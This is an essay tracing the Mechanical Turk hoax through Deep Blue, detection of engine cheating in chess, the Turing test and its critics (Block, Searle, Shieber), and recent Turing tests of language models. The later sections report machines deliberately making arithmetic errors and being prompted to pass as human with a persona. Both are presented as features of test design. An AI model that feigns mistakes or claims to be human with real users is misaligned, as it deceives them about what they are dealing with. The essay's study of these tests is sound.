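Shannon called this a clear *non sequitur*, and his own design shows why. The computer follows the same principle whether it looks one move ahead or ten, but looking further takes more computation. Any real machine can look only a limited number of moves ahead, and an opponent who sees further can beat it. Shannon noted that the designer could easily make the machine stronger or weaker by changing how far ahead it calculated.

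Even a perfect machine might not be able to beat an opponent who made no mistakes. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so with best play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon thought the starting position was probably a draw, partly because Capablanca and Alekhine had drawn 25 of the 34 games in their world championship match.

Poe's argument also depended on which show a spectator saw. Someone who went only to the afternoon endgames in London would not have seen the Turk lose, although an operator was in the cabinet then too.

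Poe made a similar argument from the fact that the Turk took longer over some moves than others. Poe thought regularity was so important in machinery that an inventor would have made a real chess machine move at fixed intervals, which he could have done by limiting the opponent's time. This is reasonable to expect of the flute player, whose cylinder turned at a steady speed, but a machine that calculates its replies may have more to work out in some positions than in others. Shannon suggested that a good program should follow checks and captures until the position settled down, which would take longer when there were many of them.

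The varying intervals between the Turk's moves were evidence against a stored performance, but Poe took them as evidence against any machine. The chess machine that Shannon later built from electrical relays took ten to fifteen seconds to reply, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. It also had a random element, so it did not always make the same move in the same position. A human operator with a watch could have moved every three minutes if Maelzel had wanted him to.

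Another of Poe's observations was more promising. He noticed that the Turk shook its head and rolled its eyes only when its next move was obvious. Poe argued that an inventor imitating thought would have done the opposite, whereas a hidden player would be too busy thinking in a difficult position to work the head. *April 1836 (Notes)* (Pollin, 1997), a commentary on Poe's essay, cites a historian of the Turk who considered this observation original. It would be a good clue if it were reliable, but Poe gives no examples or counts.

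Poe also proposed an experiment. The cloth over the Turk's left shoulder always stirred about two seconds before its arm moved. The opponent would make a move, let Maelzel copy it onto the Turk's board, wait for the cloth to stir, and then take the move back. Poe said the arm would stay still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet undone the move on the Turk's board. He concluded that whoever controlled the Turk could see the opponent's table.

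Poe reported that the Turk's arm stopped if the opponent took back a move just before the Turk replied. The hidden operator could not see this happen, because he followed the game from the discs under the Turk's own board, which Maelzel had not touched. Pollin thinks Poe's mistaken belief about what the operator could see led to this report. If the arm really did stop, the operator may have heard the opponent say something. Poe doesn't say how often he saw it happen. Still, the test was well designed, since it changed one thing at a moment the opponent chose, without involving Maelzel.

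### The winding key and the missing assistant

Willis got much better evidence by counting. He pointed out that any machine that needs winding can do only a certain amount of work before somebody has to wind it again, and that its key will turn only until the spring is tight or the weight is at the top. So the key should take many turns after a lot of work and very few after a little.

Maelzel's winding did not match the number of moves the machine made. One winding could last for the sixty-three moves of a knight's tour, yet he sometimes wound the machine again after seven moves or three, and once, probably by mistake, after none. He seemed to turn the key the same number of times at each winding. Willis concluded that the key drove nothing, except perhaps a ratchet that made the sound of winding, and compared it to the key of a child's toy watch.

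This argument requires only an ordinary knowledge of clocks, not a theory about what machines can do. It has a possible loophole, because a maker can fit a clutch that slips once the spring is fully wound and lets the key keep turning. But Maelzel would have had no reason to wind a spring that was already fully wound, so Willis's explanation is more likely.

Poe made the same point, saying that anyone used to the sound of winding machinery could tell at once that the key was not connected to a spring or a weight. Pollin traces Poe's phrases to the Scottish physicist David Brewster, whose *Letters on Natural Magic* had summarized Willis, so Poe probably did not make the observation independently.

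The key showed that the exhibitor was faking the clockwork. This was evidence against both the Turk being a machine and the popular compromise that clockwork moved the arm while Maelzel steered it. The key did not show where the player was, since someone outside the cabinet might still have worked the arm by other means. To rule that out, Willis needed his other observations, such as Maelzel walking far away from the Turk during play.

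Poe's best evidence was that Schlumberger was always missing while the Turk played. When Schlumberger fell ill on an earlier visit to Richmond, Maelzel stopped showing the Turk and gave a reason other than the illness. Poe tells a similar story about an Italian in Kempelen's household, but one scholar thinks Poe may have heard it as gossip or invented it. Schlumberger's absences were real, and they would have been just as suspicious if the Turk had played badly.

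Poe got a lot wrong about the mechanism. Like Willis, he thought the player climbed up into the figure and looked out through its chest. He thought the six candles on the cabinet were meant to help the man see through the gauze, but Pollin's notes explain that they masked the smell of the candle burning inside. Poe also thought the Turk used its left arm so that the man inside could reach across his chest and work it with his right. The operator used a pantograph, and the left-handedness may have been an oversight by Kempelen.

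Poe was right despite these mistakes because his conclusion did not depend on them. Other people had reached it long before him, and Pollin finds his case almost entirely second-hand. In a footnote, Poe explained that he was listing his observations for friends who would find them more persuasive than "the most positive *a priori* demonstration". That preference was reasonable, since the demonstration was worthless and at least one of the observations was good.

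### What the moves could show

The Turk's chess was strong evidence that something was choosing moves to suit the position. In Kempelen's and Maelzel's time, only people who understood the game were known to do this well, so spectators were right to infer a thinking player. But if they believed the clockwork was doing the thinking, they could not have discovered their mistake from the moves alone.

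The moves printed in Hunneman's collection of games from 1820 would have been the same if Mouret had sat in the next room and worked the arm by a secret wire, or if a machine had found them.

In the earlier calculation, the spectator was choosing among a hidden person, the exhibitor and a machine. Suppose all three could play equally well. A good move is then equally likely under each explanation, so seeing one doesn't change the probabilities. Only evidence that the explanations predict differently can change them, such as how far the key turns or where Schlumberger is during the game.

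In practice the candidates usually differ in playing strength, so the moves can be evidence of their source. By Walker's account, for example, Kempelen was too weak a player to have chosen the Turk's moves by himself, wherever he was standing. Spectators couldn't make the same kind of comparison with a machine, because there were no chess machines whose play they could have known.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

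By 1997 there were many chess programs to compare a machine's play with. That May the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's Deep Blue and came to suspect a hidden human, as skeptics of the Turk had. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, he hinted that a person had chosen the computer's most damaging moves.

The argument was mainly about one moment in the second game, which *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) analyzes. On its 36th move, Deep Blue could have used its queen to win some weak pawns. Programs of the time tended to take material, and Kasparov was offering the pawns as bait because he would have got active play in return. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, then put its bishop on a square that shut down his counterplay. The grandmaster John Nunn remarked in his notes that most computers, including Fritz and Hiarcs, took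 the material immediately.

Kasparov's reasoning was better than Poe's because he knew how chess machines played and saw one playing differently, whereas Poe only guessed how a machine would play. But the programs Kasparov knew were a poor guide to Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million moves a second, as Ashford notes. He also relied on a few moves that he had noticed because they were surprising.

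Later programs made the move look much less human. Silver reports that three of the best programs of 2015, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, all chose Deep Blue's move. Komodo also found that the queen move would have kept a strong advantage if White had followed it with the same bishop move, so Deep Blue had more than one good option. A computer could therefore find the move without human help, but this doesn't prove that Deep Blue found it unaided in 1997, because the later programs were stronger.

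IBM denied the accusation, saying that people had intervened only between games, to fix bugs, as the rules allowed, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. But it refused a rematch, dismantled Deep Blue, and delayed releasing the logs, the computer's record of its calculations. A commenter under Silver's article, using the name of Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, attributed this to indifference and asked why IBM should have to prove a negative. Another reader replied that IBM could have edited the logs before printing them.

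The logs are still better evidence than the move because they describe how Deep Blue chose it, but they only help people who trust that IBM kept them honestly. There is no good evidence that a person chose any of Deep Blue's moves during the games.

### Detecting engine help

Organizers now worry more about the opposite trick, a human player who secretly gets moves from a chess program. In the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov complained that Vladimir Kramnik was going to the unmonitored bathroom too often, and hinted that he was getting computer help there. Kramnik said he drank a lot of water, and he won the match, as The Paris Review recounts. The complaint resembles Poe's point about Schlumberger, but it is much weaker because players have ordinary reasons to visit the bathroom.

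Statistical tests look at the moves instead. Engines are now far stronger than any human, so a player who gets help from one should agree with engines more often than a human of his strength normally would. A simple test has four steps:

1. Collect the player's games and remove positions that tell us little, such as openings he could have memorized, moves that were forced, and games that were already decided.
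2. Run an engine on each remaining position. Record whether the player chose its favorite move and, if he didn't, how much worse his move was.
3. Find out how often honest players with the same rating (a number that estimates strength from past results) agree with the engine in similar positions.
4. Calculate how likely an honest player would be to agree at least as often as the suspect did.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that honest players of a certain rating choose the engine's top move half the time. In one game, a player has 30 positions that count and plays the engine's top move in 19 of them. This looks suspicious, but an honest player would do at least as well about one time in ten. If he keeps up the same rate over nine games, he matches the engine in 171 of 270 positions, and the chance of an honest player doing at least that well is less than one in 100,000. The test therefore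 needs many moves, because a single brilliant game or move proves very little.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the player is a teenager who has improved faster than his rating, and players of his real strength agree with the engine 57% of the time. His chance of reaching 171 out of 270 honestly is then about 2%, which is far too high to justify accusing him of cheating. The calculation also treats each position as a separate coin toss, but some games are full of obvious moves, so honest scores will vary more than it allows.

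Another problem is that testing many players will flag some honest ones by chance. Suppose that organizers check 10,000 players, 20 of whom are cheating, and flag anyone with a score that an honest player would reach by luck only once in a thousand times. They will flag about 10 honest players. If the test also catches 15 of the cheats, 40% of the people it flags are innocent. A stricter threshold would protect honest players but miss more cheats.

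Careful cheats can still escape detection. A strong player might consult an engine only once a game, at the critical moment. Over nine games this would add at most nine matches to the expected 135, well within the range of luck. Measuring the quality of the moves, with extra weight on difficult positions, should help a little.

The top move can also depend on which engine is used and how long it runs. When two moves are almost equally good, as in Deep Blue's famous position, counting only matches with the engine's top move would treat an excellent move as a miss. It is fairer to measure how much worse each move was than the best one.

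At best, a test like this shows that a player's moves were too close to an engine's for someone of his strength. It can't show whether he had a phone in his pocket or a friend signalling from the audience, so an investigator still has to look for other evidence.

Nobody could settle Kasparov's suspicion this way. The match lasted only six games, IBM's team changed the program between games, and the machine no longer exists, so nobody can test how it played without help.

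## Does the Turk count against the Turing test?

The Turk counts against a behavioral test in which the audience must rely on a showman's claim about what is producing the behavior. It does little to show that something without a mind could behave as if it had one, because a person thinking about chess chose the Turk's moves. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the best-known behavioral test of machine thought, wrote rules under which a hidden person would not count as a machine. His best-known critics accept those rules and argue that a real machine could pass without thinking.

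### Chess in two rooms

Turing's earliest test of this kind used chess. He described it at the end of his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", and *Turing’s 1948 ‘Paper Chess Machine’ Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) treats it as the prototype of his later conversational test. Computers were then too limited to play, so Turing used what he called a paper machine, a person with pencil, paper and rubber who follows written instructions exactly.

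Turing's chess experiment needs three people, A, B and C. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works the paper machine, and Turing wanted him to be both a mathematician and a chess player so that he could work fairly fast. C plays a game from a separate room without knowing whether his opponent is A or the paper machine. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell, and said he had done a less idealized version of the experiment himself. He also wrote that a player facing a paper machine distinctly feels that he is matching wits with "something alive".

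In the Turk, a person chose the chess moves and rods carried them out. Turing's paper machine reversed this, because written rules determined the moves and a person, B, carried them out. Someone who saw B at the chessboard might have credited him with the chess, whereas people made the opposite mistake about the Turk, crediting a machine with a person's play.

Turing's arrangement is also open to the Turk's trick, in which a person secretly chooses the moves. B knows how to play, so if the rules told him to throw away his queen, he could choose a better move without C finding out. Turing ruled this out by definition, since the person in a paper machine is "subject to strict discipline". In a real experiment, somebody would have to check that B had followed the rules.

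### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator in a separate room types questions to a man and a woman and has to decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before.

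Later in the paper, Turing described the machine's competitor as a man, and most people now use the simpler version, in which the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, then takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing doesn't point out the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid giving itself away. The witness also takes fifteen seconds to solve a small chess problem with a king and rook against a lone king.

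In radio talks that Łupkowski quotes, Turing allowed the machine other tricks, such as waiting before it answered or misspelling words. He wanted a jury of people who were not experts on machines. Each jury would judge many times and would sometimes be dealing with a man, so it could not just say "machine" every time. The Turk's audiences could not make such repeated comparisons, because they saw only one figure and the exhibitor never put an ordinary person behind an identical cabinet.

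### What Turing hid and what Kempelen hid

Turing hid the person and the machine from the interrogator because he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and did not want to penalise it for its looks. Kempelen, by contrast, used the Turk's body and clockwork to help persuade audiences.

| | The Turk | Turing's game of 1950 |
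|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | Figure, cabinet and motionless wheels | Typed answers |
| Who is out of sight | The operator | Both witnesses |
| The pretence | A person passes for a machine | A machine passes for a person |
| What the judge knows beforehand | What the exhibitor claims | One witness is a machine and the other is a person |
| Subject | Mostly chess | Anything |

In the Turing test, the interrogator communicates by teleprinter and cannot see the witness. This removes most of the stagecraft that worked for Kempelen, such as the candle behind the wheels and the figure's rolling eyes. But it also removes the clues that gave the Turk away, including the winding key and Schlumberger's absences, so the interrogator can judge only by the answers.

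Turing could accept a test based on behavior alone because he had already restricted which machines could take part. He wanted his definition of a machine to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He was worried that a team of engineers might grow a complete person from a single skin cell and claim to have built a thinking machine, rather than that someone might stage a hoax. He therefore admitted only digital computers, a rule that would also have kept the Turk from taking part as the machine.

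Someone still has to enforce a rule about who may take part. Suppose the organizer of a Turing test secretly replaces the program with a second person. Interrogators will then pick the right witness about half the time, as they would if the program were a perfect imitation. More conversations won't reveal the substitution, because they contain no evidence of it. Kempelen's letterboard act had already secretly put a person in the machine's place.

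Someone other than the interrogator has to control where the answers come from. An independent examiner could run the program on their own computer, with no outside connection, and see whether it still answers as well. Nobody in the Turk's audience had such control, because the exhibitor owned the machine, held the keys and decided which doors to open.

Gonçalves (2020) argues in *Machines will think* that Turing can only have meant the imitation game as a thought experiment. If so, he didn't need anyone to check that the witness was a computer, since he could simply stipulate it. Turing did say that he was asking whether imaginable computers would do well, not whether existing ones would. But he had already tried the chess version with real players, and anyone who runs the conversational version has to check that the witness is a computer.

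It also matters that the Turk involved people posing as a machine, the reverse of the pretence in the Turing test. Turing remarked that a man who tried to pass as a machine would make "a very poor showing", because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. The Turk's operators passed as a machine for decades, partly because chess involves no long sums and partly because nobody knew how a chess machine ought to play. Turing's remark assumes an interrogator who knows what calculating machines do well.

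### Writers who compare the two

Tom Standage's history of the Turk presents it as a forerunner of Deep Blue. Justin Peters, who reviewed the book for Washington Monthly, was not sure the comparison was valid, since Deep Blue ran on circuitry and programming while a man in a box operated the Turk. Peters also linked the Turk to the Turing test, writing that the test confirms a computer's intelligence by how skilfully it deceives people, and that the Turk was good at deception.

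Peters was right that the Turk and the Turing test both involve deception, but the deceptions are about different things. A program in a Turing test misleads the interrogator about whether it is a person, but it produces the conversation itself, so its success is some evidence of what it can do. The Turk's exhibitor misled spectators about who was playing, so fooling them was no evidence of what his machinery could do.

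Chatfield finds "remarkable similarities" between Kempelen's show and Turing's game. In both, he argues, a staged contest with clear rules replaces a hard question about minds. He reads Turing as holding that if the impression is robust enough, it no longer matters how the machine creates it. This fairly describes what the interrogator may consider, but it leaves out Turing's restriction to digital computers, which keeps a man in a box from counting as a success.

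Standage, as quoted by Chatfield, attributes the Turk's appeal to its spectators' "deep-seated desire to be deceived". That would be a good reason to distrust paying spectators as judges, but Turing's interrogator is supposed to be trying to identify the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses that a program has to survive questioning, over many trials, by someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. Many of the Turk's spectators were also suspicious, but they could examine only what the exhibitor showed them.

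Critics of the Turing test have mostly worried about problems the Turk doesn't illustrate. Shieber (2004), introducing a collection of papers on the test, reports Robert French's argument that the test is too hard, because an intelligent machine could be unmasked by its lack of odd bits of cultural knowledge. The Turk has no bearing on that argument. Others, including Ned Block and John Searle, argue that an unthinking machine could pass, and people are most tempted to bring up the Turk when discussing this objection.

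### Block's table of replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), set out to refute the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies, whatever anyone says. He imagined a machine that has this capacity and plainly isn't intelligent. It works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because nobody can type more than a certain number of characters in that time.
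2. They keep only the conversations in which one party's remarks are all sensible.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on in the same way until the hour is up.

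Block suggests that the programmers could make the replies consistent by imitating a particular character, such as his Aunt Bertha answering silly questions for a nephew. The machine would then converse as well as Aunt Bertha. Block thinks it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

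Block thought that a mind could be intelligent without processing information as humans do. If we met Martians who traded with us and made films we enjoyed, and then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also thought that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, not just its makers'. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun in that same conversation.

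The Turk differs from the table machine, although the two are easy to confuse because the cleverness of both comes from people out of sight. Block explains the difference with a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers because the person at the other end hears the questions and thinks about them. The table machine's programmers never hear the questions, since they finish their work before the interrogator sits down. The Turk is like the radio, because its discs carried the opponent's moves in to the operator and its pantograph carried his replies out. Block contrasts his machine with the infamous "machine" of long ago, with a small person inside who listened to the questions and answered them, and he may have had the Turk in mind.

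The Turk therefore does not support Block's claim that something without intelligence could behave sensibly, because it could play only when an intelligent person operated it from inside.

One of Block's other examples is closer to the Turk's show. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two, by a win and a loss or by two draws. Block reports that the philosopher Georges Rey told him the story was true. Maelzel also copied moves when he walked between the opponent's table and the Turk's board, but Jones lets people think the moves are his own.

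The Turk came closest to being a table machine, which only looks up stored answers, in Maelzel's first New York season, when a beginner operated it using a few memorized endgames. Unlike such a machine, she knew how to play chess, but spectators credited to skill much of what she did from memory. This strengthens a modest version of Block's objection, that stored answers can pass for understanding when the test covers little ground. The method has limits, though, because the city's amateurs would have beaten her in a full game.

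### How large the table would have to be

A table of conversations grows even faster than the table of prepared replies that a clockwork chess player would have needed. In a conversation of 1,000 characters, about 180 words, using only the 26 letters and a space, each character can be any of 27 symbols. That gives 27<sup>1000</sup> possible strings, or about 10<sup>1431</sup>. The observable universe has an estimated 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even if one atom could store a whole string, the table would need about 10<sup>1351</sup> universes.

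Most of these strings are gibberish, but leaving them out helps little. Even if only two characters on average could sensibly follow the text so far, there would be 2<sup>1000</sup> possible conversations of 1,000 characters, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. They would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after only about 266 characters, or around fifty words.

Block's machine can save space if the programmers store only one reply to each remark, because then only the interrogator's choices multiply. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters, the number of conversations to store falls from 10<sup>301</sup> to about 10<sup>150</sup>. Block also suggested holding the test in Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words. But 180 words from that vocabulary can be strung together in about 10<sup>527</sup> ways. Most of these make no sense, but the number of sensible ones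 would still be huge.

Block anticipated the objection. He roughly estimated that an hour's test would require 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, from 100 sentences with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful possibilities each. He answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. Similarly, we could reject a definition of life that made paper clips alive without having a better definition. Pruss (2024) described a similar machine, which stores every answer that a particular person, Alice, would give. He conceded that its memory would be larger than the universe, but held that the argument only needs there to be a fact about what Alice would say.

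Block's answer succeeds against anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse. It doesn't help an interrogator who wants to know what he is talking to, just as a spectator in 1783 had no need to consider whether the Turk's cabinet held more cylinders than there are atoms in the universe.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published a different thought experiment in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since a computer also works by applying rules to symbols, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough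 for understanding, however well the computer converses.

Searle's Chinese room is like the Turk in that a person hidden inside takes in messages and sends out intelligent replies. But the Turk's operator understood chess. He recognized threats, saw what his opponent wanted and chose his replies for his own reasons, so his understanding explained the Turk's behavior. The person in Searle's room only follows rules, and Searle's point is that nobody in the room understands Chinese even though there is a person inside.

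Turing's paper chess machine is a much better match. If B had not known the rules of chess and had only followed written instructions about numbers, he could have produced respectable moves without knowing that he was playing a game. The knight's tour is a partial match, because the operator understood what a knight was but needed only a diagram to complete the tour.

The usual reply to Searle is that even if the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system, including the rules and his notes, might. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, so that the whole system was inside his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say his head would then contain two systems, one of which he couldn't consult. Block thought that some systems in which a person shuffles symbols would be intelligent and others would not, depending on whether the causal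 relations among their states mirror those among our mental states.

The Turk cannot settle this dispute. Both sides would agree that when its operator was inside, the whole system understood chess because the operator did.

### Open questioning

Daniel Dennett defended the test at length in his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", arguing that unrestricted conversation is very hard to fake. Explaining why a joke is funny, for example, requires knowing what the people in it want and what the listener expects. An interrogator can move from jokes to cooking to an argument about politics, and the program's makers can't know which topic will come next. In his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett says the test was intended as a "conversation-stopper" that would surely satisfy the skeptics.

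Dennett compared the Turing test to a quick way of picking out great cities by checking whether, on any given day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and eat a particular French fish dish there. A city with all three will nearly always have much else. But the check would fail if a small town, knowing the criteria, hired an orchestra and borrowed a painting.

Kempelen, who built the Turk, knew that visitors would look for a child in the corners of the cabinet, bring magnets and make illegal moves, and he had prepared for each. The Turk therefore strengthens the objection to tests whose content the maker can predict, which include chess, prepared endgames and conversations on a fixed topic. It is much weaker evidence against tests in which the questioner can ask anything. The Turk did answer questions on its letterboard, but a hidden person was choosing the answers.

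Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, tried to use the impossible size of Block's table to defend the Turing test. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he granted that passing the test cannot logically prove intelligence, but argued that it can prove it statistically, as an interactive proof does in computer science.

A standard example of an interactive proof involves a color-blind man with a red ball and a green one, which look the same to him. A friend says they are different. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. So after twenty correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he can't see the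 difference.

In a Turing test, the interrogator's unpredictable questions serve the same purpose as the coin. Even if a table covered one in a thousand of the things the interrogator might sensibly say at each turn, the chance that it would still have a reply ready after ten turns would be one in 10<sup>30</sup>. So if the witness is still making sense by then, the interrogator can be practically certain that it is not reading from a table. It must be able to reply to remarks that nobody prepared for.

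Shieber went further in a later paper, which he summarises in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). He calculated from the physical limits on storing and moving information that no memorizing machine could pass a test of more than a few seconds. Turing seems to have had a similar thought. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* cites the philosopher Jack Copeland, who takes Turing to mean in the 1952 broadcast that we could not build a look-up machine that imitated human intellectual behavior, and that if we could, it would take years to answer each question.

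Shieber's argument succeeds against the table, which was supposed to be the clearest case of an unthinking machine that passes. But it doesn't cover other devices Block imagined, such as a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. This computer solves the same equations over and over, so its memory need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block thought it would mimic thought without thinking, though he admitted that he had only sketched the argument. Shieber's argument also doesn't cover every version of Searle's rule book, which doesn't have to be a table of whole conversations.

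The other gap is that a person could be hidden inside the machine, as in the Turk. A human brain fits into a cabinet three and a half feet long and can answer unexpected questions for hours, so no limit on storage rules out a person. The interrogator can conclude from Shieber's calculation that the replies come from something more than a list, but that could be a hidden operator. Only Turing's restriction to digital computers, if someone enforces it, excludes the operator.

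Dennett accepted an amended version of the definition Block was attacking, in which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies by a method that avoids an explosive growth in searching. Block rightly pointed out that this concedes his main claim, since it makes intelligence depend on how the machine works inside. But an interrogator can often infer from a long, open conversation that the machine meets this condition, so the concession weakens the test very little in practice.

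### Turing on consciousness

Turing had already faced a more sweeping objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. He thought a machine could easily signal pleasure or grief without feeling either.

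Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another man thinks is to be that man. People do not usually argue about this, he wrote, but keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to extend the convention to a machine that did well enough under questioning, and compared the test to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it like a parrot.

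Turing gave a sample of an oral examination in which an examiner questions a witness who has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, the witness says, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that people mean a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these an easy contrivance, a phrase he thought better suited to a recording of someone reading a sonnet. The Turk's nods and rolling eyes could have been easy contrivances. Its replies to unexpected moves were more like the witness's answers, and they came from a hidden person who understood chess.

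Turing's reply shows that Jefferson's standard, taken strictly, would exclude other people as well as machines. It doesn't show that a machine that passed the test would feel anything. Turing acknowledged that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he thought we could answer his question without solving that mystery.

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* disputes the comparison with other people, arguing that we accept any human being as a thinker on sight, without judging their answers. The Turk partly supports this. Spectators argued for decades about whether there was a mind behind its moves, but anyone who had seen Schlumberger climb out of the cabinet would have stopped arguing at once, without asking him a question. But recognizing a human gives us no way to judge a machine, whose body tells us much less about whether it can think.

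## What have Turing tests of language models found?

Researchers have recently run Turing's game with language models, AI systems that learn to write from large amounts of text. In the best-known study, interrogators picked a model over a real person in 73% of games. In another, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly picked the person. The two teams tested different models, gave them different instructions and followed different procedures, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

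### The three-party test

The 73% figure comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen. They first posted their results in March 2025, and the journal version, published in May 2026, adds a longer test.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was the human. Games lasted up to five minutes. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and nobody found out after a round whether the verdict was right. The software delayed the AI's replies according to the length of the messages. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages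 and 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. Each language model received a prompt, or written instructions, before the conversation began. The basic prompt instructed the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also explained the game and supplied some recent news. A longer prompt added the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

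The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human. Pure guessing would give 50%.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

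Jones and Bergen say that a system passes if interrogators do no better than chance at identifying the person. Careless interrogators would also do no better than chance, which is why the researchers included ELIZA. Interrogators usually identified it as the machine, so they can't all have been choosing at random.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human 73% of the time, so reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine more often than chance. Jones and Bergen concede that one could therefore say the model failed to be indistinguishable from people. They answer that some real people also seem more human than others, and that a successful machine may be above average. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

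The journal version adds a longer test to address the complaint that five minutes is too short. Another 205 Prolific participants played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

### How much the persona mattered

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its success rate in the Turing test, from 36% to 73%. Without one, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take" to do so.

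Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail trivially by saying it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behavior into a model, which would then need no prompt.

The people who wrote the persona never saw the interrogators' questions, and the model composed every reply, so their role was different from that of the Turk's operator. The persona was closer to Kempelen's plan to make his speaking machine look like a small child so that people would forgive its mistakes. An interrogator who thinks he is chatting with a shy, slangy teenager won't expect much of the conversation. But the human witnesses were also strangers typing short messages, so the persona didn't lower the standard much.

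### The Canterbury test

In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (first reported January 2025, revised August 2026), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues argue that no earlier test, including Jones and Bergen's, had followed Turing's instructions closely. They point out that Turing set neither a time limit nor a 50% passing mark. The five minutes he mentioned were part of a prediction about what computers would manage by about 2000. He asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man imitates a woman, so Temtsin and colleagues ran that game too.

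The researchers recruited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and ended up with 185 participants, who each took part once, and 37 games of each kind. The interrogator sat in one room with a laptop for each witness, and the human witness sat in another. There was no time limit. To give a verdict, the interrogator stuck notes reading "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the two laptops, then moved a chess piece in front of a camera to call the experimenter. The researchers kept computer science and philosophy students out of the games that included a computer, because Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines.

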